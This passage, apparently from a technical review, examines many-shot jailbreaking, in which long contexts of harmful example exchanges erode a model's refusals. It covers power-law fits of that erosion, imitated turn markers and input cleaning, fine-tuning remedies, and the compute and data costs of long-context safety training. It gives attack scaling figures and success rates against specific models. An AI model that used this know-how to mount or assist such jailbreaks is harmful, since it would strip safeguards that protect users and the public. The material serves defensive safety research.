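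Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of the harmful requests in the short form, 92 percent with skipped positions, 80 percent with neutral text in between and 60 percent with real history. If refusals of the harmless counterparts stay constant, distance accounts for 3 points, dilution for 12 and content for 20. If neutral text placed before the conversation lowers refusals by much less than 12 points, dilution reduces refusals mainly in combination with distance. With 1,000 requests per form and refusal rates near 80 percent, the difference between two forms has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so effects of 5 points or more should be detectable.

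To compare remedies, the researchers would fine-tune copies of one open model that already handles 128,000 tokens. Each copy would train on the same conversations and responses in a different form: short, with skipped positions, padded with neutral text to 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, or with real histories of either length. The test conversations and histories would have to be new.

If the copy trained with skipped positions did as well as the one trained on 128,000 tokens of neutral text, developers could avoid most of the cost of training on long examples. If training on neutral text helped only in tests with neutral text, they would need to train on realistic histories. If the copy trained on short conversations showed no decline in any form of the test, they would need neither long examples nor realistic histories. Testing the copies trained at 32,000 tokens at 128,000 would show whether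 training had prevented the decline or only moved it to longer contexts.

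## Whether training slows the erosion or only postpones it

As harmful examples accumulate in a context, the model's safety erodes. Safety training can slow this erosion by weakening the effect of each added example, or only postpone it by making the model safer at the start, so that an attacker needs more examples.

At Anthropic, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, found that such examples erode refusals along a power law, and that fine-tuning changed the starting point but not the slope. The power law is:

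R(n) = C × n⁻ᵃ + K

Here R(n) is the model's resistance after n harmful examples, measured as the average negative log probability it gives to a harmful response. C sets the starting point, a sets how fast resistance falls, and K is the floor it approaches as n grows. If K is zero, a log-log plot of resistance against n is a straight line with slope −a.

Suppose K is zero and the model usually complies once its resistance has fallen to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37 percent. If each example takes about 125 tokens, an attacker needs the following:

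| Starting point C | Rate a | Harmful examples needed | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 64 | 8,000 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 256 | 32,000 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 | 512,000 |

Doubling C lowers the probability of a harmful response after one example from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 9 million, but it only quadruples the number of examples the attacker needs. Halving a leaves the model no safer after one example, but it multiplies the number of examples needed by 64.

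Postponement can still be enough if the context window ends before resistance falls too low. A million-token window holds about 8,000 examples of this size, so with a at 0.5, C would have to be about 89 to keep resistance above 1 across the whole window. The developer would have to raise C again whenever the window grew. With a smaller a, C could be much lower and would need smaller increases. A higher K would also help at any length, but Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in K.

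### Why the slope might resist training

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation for an unchanged slope. They treat a model as if it were unsure which of several behaviours the context calls for, and as if each example shifted probability toward the behaviour that best explains it. With one safe and one unsafe behaviour, this gives:

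odds of unsafe behaviour after n examples = starting odds × rⁿ

where r is how many times more likely each example is under the unsafe behaviour than under the safe one. If the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 and r is 2, about 10 examples make the two behaviours equally likely. If training lowers the starting odds to 1 to a million, it takes about 20. A start that is a thousand times safer therefore costs the attacker only ten more examples, unless training also lowers r.

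Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction tuning. Tuning had lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought it back. They also trained small models on artificial data and then fine-tuned them to favour one pattern over four others. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the starting probability of each pattern. Preference optimization also changed what the models had learned about each pattern, but it damaged the favoured pattern too.

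The explanation fits Chen and colleagues' finding that each added harmful example moves a model's activations further from refusal, but it isn't proven. On real models, the Bayesian formula and the power law fitted about equally well, and Arora and colleagues don't claim that language models really are Bayesian learners.

### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports a different result from Anthropic's. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples made the slope much flatter.

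Some training examples contained 8 to 65 exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions or insults the user, followed by one in which it behaves properly. The model trained only on that last response, so it practised breaking the pattern. In the insult examples, the proper response was a polite answer, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, which Ackerman and Panickssery included to preserve the model's ability to chat and to learn from examples.

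They combined fine-tuning with input cleaning, in which the company running a model removes from users' text any special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. An attacker can then only imitate the markers with ordinary labels, which makes the model less likely to treat the invented conversation as real. Half of the harmful training examples used such imitations.

The tests used up to 48 harmful examples, or roughly 6,000 tokens. Two of the four test sets drew new questions from the sources used in training, and the other two used different sources. The table gives the slope of the fitted line for each set. A negative slope means resistance falls as examples accumulate.

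| Test set | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, training source | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, second source | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Harmful questions, third source | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Insults, training source | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Ackerman and Panickssery found that adding fine-tuning to cleaning eliminated the decline in resistance on three sets and roughly halved it on the fourth, compared with cleaning alone. Surprisingly, the fourth set came from a source the model had trained on. Fine-tuning moved the starting point very little, so their result is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's.

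They also had two other models judge the responses at the largest number of examples. These are the percentages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet found appropriate:

| Test set | Neither | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, training source | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, second source | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, third source | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
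| Insults, training source | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Cleaning alone was enough for the harmful questions but not for the insults. It may also work less well on stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B resisted some of the cleaned attacks only because it couldn't interpret the unfamiliar labels.

### Checks on normal behaviour

Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning neither stopped the model from learning from examples nor made it refuse more harmless requests. Either problem would have made the flatter slope of little use. On 200 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the fine-tuned model refused significantly less often than the original, and it refused 200 harmful ones at least as often. It did as well as the original on a task that a model can work out only from examples in the prompt. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation over two turns, it scored 7.73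 out of 10 and the original 7.85, a difference within the margin of error.

The only drawback Ackerman and Panickssery found was in style. After a long ordinary conversation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's reply 53 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22 percent. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges saw one reply at a time, they found no significant difference in how appropriate the two models' replies were. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied ordinary conversations in the training data would reduce the problem.

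They rejected one variant that flattened the slope even further. It trained the model to predict the bad responses in the context as well as the good one at the end, and they judged the risk of teaching it bad behaviour too high.

### Why the results differ

Ackerman and Panickssery write that their fine-tuned model generalized beyond its training set only when the training data included the imitation markers. If they are right, variety in the training examples matters more than length.

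The studies also differ in how many harmful examples they used. Anil and colleagues trained on contexts with up to 10 and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained with up to 49 or 65, depending on the behaviour, and tested with at most 48. Their model never faced more harmful examples than it had seen in training, so the flat slope may not continue beyond that range. If it doesn't, a developer would have to train at every length where the slope needs to be flat, which would favour full-length training. But the difference in range can't easily explain the whole disagreement. If training flattened the slope only within the trained range, Anil and colleagues' curve should have been flat up to 10 examples and fallen afterwards, whereas they describe a slope that training left largely unchanged.

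The models differ too. Anthropic used its own Claude models, and a result on one open model with 8 billion parameters may not apply to them.

Ackerman and Panickssery's projection suggests that some of their improvement only postpones the erosion. On the set where resistance still fell, they estimate that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They treat this as out of reach because they give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. But Meta built the model, Llama 3.1 8B, for 128,000 tokens, enough for about 1,000 such examples, so anyone could test the projection directly. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might help if resistance started to fall again.

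### Meta's training for Llama 3

Meta had already used similar training in a commercial-scale model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes supervised fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour in contexts that contain demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. Meta reports that this neutralized the effect of longer attacks, "even for 256-shot attacks" (those with 256 harmful examples), and had little or no effect on needless refusals. At 125 tokens each, 256 examples would take up about 32,000 tokens, or a quarter of Llama 3's window.

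This is the best evidence that such training can work at larger scale, but it doesn't show whether training slows the erosion or only postpones it. A model could withstand 256 examples because its resistance falls slowly or because it started very high, and Meta publishes no curve that would distinguish the two. It also doesn't give the lengths or number of its training examples. The results come from Meta's internal tests, which outsiders can't reproduce, and the published comparisons with other companies' models cover only the largest version, with 405 billion parameters.

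Outside tests of the smallest Llama 3.1 model are less encouraging. Before Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned it, the model gave inappropriate replies to 44 percent of the questions in one harmful set and 96 percent in the insult set after seeing 48 examples. Chen and colleagues got past its refusals more than half the time with 32 examples. Meta may have protected its largest model better, or the training may not have carried over to attacks unlike those in Meta's data. Meta's test also ends with a request unrelated to the earlier exchanges, which may make it easier for the model to break from their pattern.

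### The argument from exponential growth

If training examples had to cover every long context separately, either slowing the erosion or postponing it would take too many examples to be practical. *LLM Reinforcement in Context* (Rivasseau, 2025) argues that the number of examples needed to cover all possible cases of abuse in a context of l tokens grows at least as fast as kˡ, where k is a constant greater than 1. *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models*, published a month later, repeats the argument. Rivasseau concludes that safety training over long contexts is difficult and resource-intensive, though not impossible, and proposes inserting reminders at regular intervals instead.

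Rivasseau cites *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) for the exponential growth, but that paper counts the possible responses to a prompt, not the examples a developer needs for training. Lin and colleagues wanted to find out whether a given prompt could ever produce a harmful response. If a model chooses among 10 likely tokens at each step, it can produce 10²⁰ different responses of 20 tokens, too many for a tester to check one by one. Even for testing, Lin and colleagues avoid checking them all by searching first where a harmful response seems most likely.

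Inferring the number of examples needed from the number of possible contexts assumes that a model learns nothing from one context that applies to another. If that were true, safety training on short contexts would fail too, because even with k as low as 2, lengthening a context from 100 to 400 tokens would multiply the examples needed by about 10⁹⁰. Yet models learn to refuse requests they have never seen. Ackerman and Panickssery trained a model on 4,000 examples, in contexts of up to several thousand tokens, and the training also protected it on two sets of questions from new sources.

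Safety training can carry over to greater lengths too, as Huang and colleagues found for most of their models. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five open models against attacks that add text of a fixed length to a harmful request, then tested them with other lengths. Training with 20 added tokens reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 added tokens by at least 30 percent. For a simplified transformer, they proved that the training length needs to grow only with the square root of the attack's length, so an attack 100 times as long requires training text 10 times as long. The proof assumes that the added text isn't much longer than the original prompt, so it doesn't cover a short request buried in a very long context.

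Theoretical work on how transformers generalize also contradicts exponential growth as a general rule. *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2023) gives upper bounds on the gap between training and test error that don't depend explicitly on sequence length. The best earlier bound of this kind grew only logarithmically with length. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves a bound on prediction error that depends on the number of training sequences but not on their length. Both results concern test data that resembles the training data, so they are relevant to how many examples a developer needs but not to whether short examples are enough.

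Other theorems address length itself. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) shows that for some simple two-layer transformers, training on inputs up to a certain finite length is enough to generalize to any length, although the required length can be very large for complex tasks. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that adding examples often doesn't determine whether a model generalizes to longer inputs. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) finds that, for a fixed number of training tokens, longer examples can be exponentially more efficient than more examples. This supports some training on long examples, but for almost the opposite reason to Rivasseau's.

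Rivasseau could fairly object that training is no guarantee, because these theorems limit average error, while an attacker looks for the worst case and needs only one success. But reminders are no guarantee either. Rivasseau shows that inserting a reminder of s tokens every t tokens keeps the reminders' share of the context near s/t, however long the context grows. For example, 100 tokens of reminders in every 2,000 would remain about 5 percent of the context. Rivasseau infers that the model will always give the reminders at least a fixed share of its attention, but this doesn't follow, because attention also depends on how highly the model scores each token.

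Neither paper includes an experiment. Rivasseau's evidence is a reminder that Anthropic tested in long conversations in September and October 2025. Users complained that the reminder kept returning Claude to its standard personality. This suggests that reminders can change a model's manner, but the complaints don't show whether Claude refused harmful requests more often.

Reminders also depend on training carrying over to unfamiliar contexts, which the argument rules out. A model follows a safety reminder because training taught it to follow instructions and to recognize what the reminder forbids. Adding reminders to a 500,000-token context doesn't make that context any more familiar to the model.

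## The compute cost of long safety training

Long safety training could take too much compute even though, contrary to Rivasseau's claim, it doesn't need exponentially many examples. As an example gets longer, the model has more tokens to process and does more work on each one. A developer can estimate the compute needed before training.

### Operations per token

Let N be the number of parameters the model uses for each token, L the number of layers, d the combined width of a layer's attention heads and s the length of the example. The forward pass uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, for a total of about 6N per token.

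Attention adds work that depends on length. In each layer, comparing a token with one earlier token takes about 2d operations, and adding that token's information to the output takes another 2d. A token has s/2 earlier tokens on average, so this comes to 2ds operations per layer, or 6ds with the backward pass. Over all layers:

operations per token ≈ 6N + 6Lds

The table applies this to a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which matches Llama 3 8B.

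| Example length (tokens) | Attention term relative to 6N | Operations per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 7% | 51 |
| 32,768 | 54% | 74 |
| 131,072 | 2.1 times | 151 |
| 1,048,576 | 17 times | 873 |

The two terms are equal at about 61,000 tokens. Below that length, the compute needed for an example grows roughly in proportion to its length. Far above it, doubling the length almost quadruples the compute. An example of a million tokens is 256 times as long as one of 4,096 but takes about 4,400 times as many operations.

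### The price of one run

Suppose a developer fine-tunes this model on 8,000 safety examples, the most Huang and colleagues used in a run. Nvidia's H100, a widely rented GPU (the type of processor used for most AI training), can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second at the usual precision. Training reaches only part of that speed, and 40 percent is a reasonable assumption. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's rental price at $2.95 per hour in late November.

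*Untied Ulysses* (Ghadia, Abraham and colleagues, 2026) reports training speeds for Llama 3 8B on eight H100s at context lengths from 128,000 to 5 million tokens. As a check, the third column below uses the speed of a standard method, the fastest tested at the three lengths shown.

| Example length (tokens) | GPU-hours from the formula | GPU-hours from measured speed | Rental cost from the formula |
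|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 14 | Not measured | $40 |
| 131,072 | 111 | 126 | $330 |
| 524,288 | 1,356 | 1,326 | $4,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 5,140 | 4,902 | $15,200 |

The estimates and measurements differ by at most 12 percent. Going from 32,768 tokens to a million makes each example 32 times as long and the run about 380 times as expensive. Many research groups could still afford the $15,200, but the run would take almost four weeks on a single machine with eight GPUs.

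Less efficient software raises these figures. At a million tokens, the built-in method in PyTorch, a popular training library, ran at about half the speed of the one used in the table, which would raise the cost to about $27,500. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a basic setup that took 17 seconds per step at 32,000 tokens on eight H100s. A short run of 1,000 such steps, with one example per GPU, would take 38 GPU-hours and cost about $110.

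Rental prices affect the cost less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, when transactions averaged $2.74. At those prices, the million-token run would cost between about $14,000 and $18,000. Prices may keep changing, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of Nvidia's chips.

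### Fitting a long example into memory

Until recently, memory was a more immediate obstacle than price. Bekman and colleagues found that a basic setup for Llama 3.1 8B ran out of memory above 32,000 tokens, even on H100s with 80 GB each. They calculate that the parameters, gradients and optimizer state (running averages that guide each update) take about 18 bytes per parameter. For 8 billion parameters, that is about 144 GB, nearly all the memory of two H100s, before the model processes any tokens.

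This part stays the same as examples get longer, but the activations grow. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and keeping all of them for a million tokens would be impractical. Developers therefore use recomputation, also called activation checkpointing. They save only the input to each layer and recalculate the rest during the backward pass. This adds roughly one extra forward pass, or a third more computation.

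The saved inputs are still large. Each one has 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes, and there is one for every token in each of the 32 layers:

1,048,576 × 4,096 × 2 × 32 ≈ 275 billion bytes

That is 275 GB, more than three H100s can hold.

The final layer also needs a lot of memory, because it produces a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary at every position. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 entries, one copy of these scores takes about 538 GB of memory for a million tokens. Bekman and colleagues avoid storing all the scores at once by tiling, in which the GPU calculates the scores and training loss for a small piece of the text, discards the scores and moves on to the next piece. Tiling works for every part of the model except attention, because the other parts process each token separately.

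The main remedy for the saved inputs is to split one example across several GPUs. Both research teams built on a method called Ulysses, in which each of eight GPUs holds an eighth of the tokens and processes them independently until attention, which needs the whole text. The GPUs then exchange data so that each has every token but only 4 of the layer's 32 attention heads. After calculating attention for those heads, they exchange data again and return to their own parts of the text. An alternative, ring attention, leaves the tokens where they are and passes the information needed for attention from one GPU to the next.

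With eight GPUs, the saved inputs for a million tokens take about 34 GB per GPU, and the parameters, gradients and optimizer state take 18 GB if the GPUs also divide those. This leaves 28 GB for everything else. In Bekman and colleagues' tests, tiling the final scores, splitting the text, and moving the optimizer state off the GPUs into the computer's main memory were enough to train on 1.1 million tokens with eight H100s.

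Moving the saved inputs to ordinary memory as well (offloading) and tiling more of each layer raised the limit to 3.7 million tokens. Ordinary memory can then run out instead of GPU memory. For Llama 3.1 70B on 32 GPUs, the saved inputs for 3 million tokens would take 915 GiB on each eight-GPU machine, about half the ordinary memory the team's machines had.

Newer systems reduce memory use further. The data exchange in Ulysses needs large temporary buffers for all the attention heads at once. Ghadia and colleagues process the heads in small groups and reuse the same buffers, which let them train on 5 million tokens with eight H100s at about the same speed as before. *Out of the Memory Barrier* (2026) processes the text in chunks with offloading, and reports that peak GPU memory stays nearly constant as the context grows.

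Recomputation also slows training less than it used to. At 512,000 tokens, Ghadia and colleagues stored the outputs of attention instead of recomputing them, which made training about 23 percent faster and used about half a gigabyte more memory.

Memory therefore no longer prevents full-length training of a model this size, but the time per example still grows steeply. One step on a single example of 3.7 million tokens took Bekman and colleagues an hour and 48 minutes on eight GPUs. A step on one of 15 million tokens took almost seven and a half hours on 32 GPUs, which would cost about $700 at current prices.

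### A frontier-size model

A larger model takes more compute per token to train, but longer examples increase that compute by a smaller proportion. In a standard transformer with L layers and width d, the parameter count N is roughly 12Ld², so for an example of s tokens the attention term is about s/(12d) times the parameter term. Examples must therefore be longer in a wider model before attention dominates.

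The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At a million tokens, its attention term is about 5 times 6N, compared with 17 times for the 8-billion-parameter model. Training it on the same 8,000 examples would take about 91,000 H100-hours at 40 percent utilization and cost about $270,000.

Leading models now typically use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained such a model at Nvidia, with 2 trillion total parameters. On 512 GPUs, a training step of 4 million tokens took 5.1 seconds with examples of 8,000 tokens and 35.8 seconds with examples of a million. GPU time per token rose sevenfold, while the formula predicts a sixteenfold rise for the 8-billion-parameter model.

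At that speed, 8,000 examples of a million tokens would take 2,000 steps, or about 10,200 GPU-hours. Fan and colleagues ran their main tests on Nvidia's GB300 systems. If the 512 GPUs were the same kind and rented at the B300 price of $10.85 per GPU-hour reported by EconoTimes, the run would cost about $110,000. It would take only about twice as many GPU-hours as the 8-billion-parameter model needs, mainly because the GPUs are much faster and this model uses a fraction of its parameters at a time.

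The number and length of the examples affect these estimates far more than the rental price does. A developer might not need every example to be full length. If only 800 of the 8,000 had a million tokens and the rest had 32,768, training the 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $1,550 instead of $15,200.

Developers might also need to train beyond the deployment length. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length*, extended Llama 3 models to a million tokens in stages. Above 128,000 tokens, the models did best at a given length after training on longer examples. Scores at 256,000 tokens, for instance, peaked after training at 512,000. These were capability tests, but if safety behaves the same way, a developer would have to train at twice the deployment length, which takes about 3.6 times as much compute in this range.

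### Sparse attention

Attention accounts for most of the compute used on very long examples, so reducing it saves the most. In sparse attention, each token attends to only k selected earlier tokens, so the attention term becomes 12Ldk, which does not depend on the length of the text. With k at 2,048, this term would add only 7 percent to 6N at any length, and the million-token run would cost about $900. The real saving would be smaller because selecting the tokens also takes compute, which can grow with length.

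Some 2026 models, such as Solar Open 2, reduce the cost by using full attention in only a quarter of their layers. The same change to the 8-billion-parameter model would cut the attention term to about a quarter and the cost of the million-token run to roughly $4,400.

A developer can also use sparse attention only during training. Fedosov, Sazhin and colleagues did this with Qwen3 8B on a single 16 GB GPU in *Long-Context Fine-Tuning with Limited VRAM* (2026). Their method divides earlier text into 64-token chunks, uses a summary of each chunk to find the most relevant ones, and attends to selected tokens within them. It also trains on one 2,048-token segment at a time and moves older text out of GPU memory. Ordinary training failed at 4,096 tokens, while this method ran at 32,768.

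At 2,048 tokens, the two methods produced almost equally good models. When tested with full attention, the models had perplexities of 15.50 and 15.46, compared with 19.19 before training. The team couldn't make this comparison above 4,096 tokens because full attention didn't fit on the GPU.

Two of the method's limitations matter for safety training. The choice of chunks leaks a little information about later tokens, and the model starts learning to use it after roughly 100 to 200 million training tokens. A dataset of only 8,000 examples, each 32,768 tokens long, exceeds that range at 262 million tokens. The selection could also miss the harmful passage in a long document. Training would then reward the model for refusing without that passage in its input, which could teach it to refuse harmless requests.

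### Training through only some tokens

A safety example usually has a long context and a short response, so most of the backward pass goes through the context. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, avoid most of that computation by running the usual forward pass on the full text but sending gradients through only a small number of positions. For models that generate text from left to right, they recommend the last positions, because those can use information from everything before them.

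With 100 to 500 positions, the method matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning in nearly all the tests, which covered common sense, mathematics, and questions about images and videos. It cut total GPU memory use by up to 19 percent.

The savings would be larger at a million tokens. The forward pass accounts for a third of the operations in the formula, so skipping nearly all of the backward pass would reduce the cost of the million-token run to about $5,000. The GPUs would no longer need the 275 GB of saved inputs, but they would still have to keep the attention data of the earlier tokens, which takes about 137 GB for Llama 3 8B.

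It is unclear whether this would work for safety. To refuse because of a passage 200,000 tokens back, the model must give that passage a high attention score, which depends on how it represents both the passage and the request. Gradients from the last few hundred positions train the model to look for harmful text when it responds, but they do much less to train it to represent that text as harmful when it first processes it. None of the published tests measured refusals or used inputs of comparable length.

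Wang and colleagues found some evidence for training a model to predict the input as well as the response. They did this for long examples because they worried that the response alone would give the model too little to learn from. Training only on responses lowered the score at a million tokens from 69.6 to 66.4, but slightly raised the scores at 128,000 and 256,000. A 100-token refusal makes up only 0.01 percent of a million-token example.

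### Many responses to one context

Developers can also share the computation for a long context across many requests. For example, a developer could write 20 separate requests about a large codebase, half of them harmful, and let each request and its response attend to the codebase but not to the other requests. The model then processes the codebase only once, and the gradients from all 20 responses are added together before they pass back through the codebase.

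With 20 requests per context, 8,000 examples need only 400 long contexts. If each request and response has 500 tokens, the million-token run would cost about $770. The contexts would be less varied, which is a drawback because varied examples help safety training generalize. But including both a harmful and a harmless request about the same codebase would teach the model to base its decision on the request rather than on the context's length or subject.

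Sharing a context is even more useful in preference optimization. In standard DPO, both the model being trained and the frozen original process the context twice, once with each response, which takes about 2.7 times the compute of supervised fine-tuning. If the two responses share one pass through the context, the compute falls to about 1.3 times that of supervised fine-tuning.

Bekman and colleagues warn that joining unrelated short examples into one long sequence is equivalent to training on a large batch of short examples, so it is no substitute for training on long ones.

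### Reinforcement learning on long rollouts

The most realistic safety training for agents has the model carry out long tasks and rewards safe behaviour. This takes far more compute than supervised fine-tuning, in which the text already exists and the GPUs can process all its tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model must generate its part of each rollout one token at a time, because every token depends on those before it.

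The formula leaves out the time spent reading memory, which makes generating text slow. To produce each token, the GPU has to read the model's parameters and the stored attention data for all earlier tokens. For Llama 3 8B, the attention data takes up about 17 GB per rollout at 131,072 tokens and 137 GB at a million. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it spends most of its time moving data rather than calculating.

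Reinforcement learning also needs several attempts at each task. A common approach is to train the model to favour the attempts that scored above average. The table assumes 16 attempts per task, with the model writing a quarter of each attempt and tools supplying the rest. It also assumes that GPUs read memory at full speed and never wait for tools, so the real figures would be higher.

| Rollout length (tokens) | GPU-seconds to train on one existing example | GPU-seconds for one task with 16 attempts | Cost of 8,000 tasks |
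|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 50 | 3,200 | $21,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 2,300 | 137,000 | $900,000 |

Reinforcement learning takes about 60 times as much compute per task at both lengths. Generating the rollouts accounts for about two-thirds of the total, and training on them for most of the rest.

Training is also harder because the reward often arrives only at the end, so a single score has to guide every decision in a million-token rollout. Serious safety failures are also rare in a model that already behaves fairly well. If it misbehaves in 1 percent of attempts, all 16 attempts will be safe in about 85 percent of tasks. Those attempts all get the same safety score, so comparing them gives no training signal about safety. The developer would need harder tasks, more attempts or a score that distinguishes degrees of safe behaviour.

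To use less compute, a developer could take a saved million-token rollout, stop just before a decision that matters for safety, and have the model write 16 short continuations from there. Ding and colleagues similarly copied a coding session to test models at different points. If the continuations shared one pass through the history, each task would take roughly a fortieth of the compute needed for 16 full rollouts. This would train the model to respond well to a long history, but it wouldn't train the model to avoid creating a dangerous one.

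### Compared with the rest of training

Whether long safety training takes too much compute depends on how much a developer already uses. Apertus 1.5 is a convenient comparison because its smaller version has 8 billion parameters and the team published the number of training tokens. The table estimates H100 GPU-hours at 40 percent utilization. For the two Apertus stages, it counts only the parameter term, so it slightly understates their compute.

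| Training | GPU-hours | Relative to supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus continued pretraining, 4 trillion tokens | 135,000 | 25 times |
| Apertus supervised fine-tuning, 159 billion tokens | 5,360 | 1 |
| 8,000 safety examples of 32,768 tokens | 14 | 0.3% |
| 8,000 safety examples of 262,144 tokens | 374 | 7% |
| 8,000 safety examples of 1,048,576 tokens | 5,140 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning, 8,000 tasks of 131,072 tokens | 7,100 | 1.3 times |
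| Reinforcement learning, 8,000 tasks of 1,048,576 tokens | 305,000 | 57 times |

The Apertus team could therefore have trained on 8,000 safety examples that filled the model's entire 262,144-token window using about 7 percent of the compute of its main fine-tuning stage, so compute is not a convincing reason to avoid supervised safety training at that length. At a million tokens each, the same number of examples would nearly double the compute needed for fine-tuning, and a developer would have good reason to use fewer of them or choose a method that needs less compute. Reinforcement learning on 8,000 million-token rollouts would take more than twice as much compute as the continued pretraining.

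These figures cover a single successful run. Developers usually need several runs to choose the data and settings, and they also have to test the result. Wang and colleagues report that eight A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100, took about five minutes to read a single million-token input. At that speed, a safety test the size of LongSafetyBench, with 1,201 questions, would take about 800 GPU-hours if every input had a million tokens. A developer who trains only on short examples would need the same amount of testing to find out whether the model is safe at that length.

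## The cost of producing long safety examples

Writing and checking long safety examples can cost far more than training a small model on them. Huang and colleagues' set of about 17,000 examples, averaging 40,900 tokens each, holds about 695 million tokens. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on all of it once would cost about $115 in GPU rental. Generating that much text with a commercial model would cost roughly $10,000, and paying people to read it all would cost more than a million dollars.

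### What a useful example needs

A useful example has a believable long context, something in that context that changes what the model should do, a correct response, and a way to check the response. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. An agent sets up a 3D lighting tool that works only with a certain version of the graphics driver. Later, the agent plans to install a newer driver to train a model. The update would normally be routine, but here it would break the lighting tool, so the agent should stop. A reviewer can confirm this by comparing the two steps.

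Joining unrelated short texts provides only the long context, and not a very believable one. If a developer put 50 unrelated chats before an ordinary refusal, the refusal would be just as correct without them, so the model would practise ignoring the earlier text rather than using it.

Models still benefit somewhat from learning to ignore irrelevant text. In *Generalizing From Short to Long*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 2 model to find identifiers planted in essays. When the training examples contained only the relevant sentence, the model did worse on tests that surrounded the sentence with other text. When the training examples included about 1,000 tokens of essay around the sentence, the model scored above 90 percent on tests of up to 32,000 tokens. Training with 64,000 tokens of essay worked best, especially when the model had to find several values.

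### Writing a context around an existing question

Developers usually make long training data by giving a model a long document and asking it to write a question and answer. Zhu and colleagues reverse this in a method they call context synthesis:

1. Take an existing question and answer that depend on a text, and set the text aside.
2. Have a model write a new background text of about 2,000 words that leads to both the question and the answer, with plenty of incidental detail.
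3. Join it with texts written for other questions, ten in all, to make a context of roughly 27,000 tokens.

The method doesn't need a model that handles long text well, and people wrote the answers used for training. Zhu and colleagues made 1,600 examples this way and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them along with ordinary chats. The model averaged 38.6 on eight LongBench tasks, compared with 25.4 when a model wrote the questions and answers from the original texts, and 23.4 with ordinary chats alone. LongAlign, the general long-context set that Huang and colleagues mixed with their safety data, lowered the score to 19.6.

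These results measure capability, and the comparison gives context synthesis an advantage. Its questions and answers came from the training sets of the same eight tasks, so they matched the test's format, while the other method had to generate its own.

Zhu and colleagues also propose checking data quality by training once with the contexts and once without them. If the results are the same, the contexts are only adding length. The usual method failed this check, and context synthesis passed. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison with their stripped examples, and the contexts accounted for a little over a third of the improvement.

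Context synthesis could suit safety training because developers already have many short safety examples. They could start with a question that is harmless by itself, like the one about chocolate in the example of the neighbour's dog. A model could then write an innocent context and a harmful one for it, with a different correct response for each. Context synthesis wouldn't help with a request for a nerve agent recipe, which a model should refuse in any context.

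### Building long examples with a short-context model

A model with a short context window can also produce long examples if it never has to read a whole one. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write an instruction that required information from several documents, then used a search system to find relevant documents among 10 million web pages. GPT-4o summarized the documents in chunks of at most 4,000 tokens, keeping only the information needed to follow the instruction, and repeated this until the summaries were short enough to read together. It then wrote a response from the summaries. The training example contains the full documents, the instruction and the response, but not the summaries.

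This produced 69,000 examples averaging 66,800 tokens, or 4.6 billion tokens in total. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on them together with other long and short data, and the model scored 69.6 on RULER at a million tokens. Without the synthetic examples, it scored 63.5. With only short examples, it scored 46.6, slightly below the 48.1 it reached with an adjusted position encoding and no further training. Most of the gain from long data therefore came from the other long texts. RULER measures capability, so these scores don't show whether refusals would improve.

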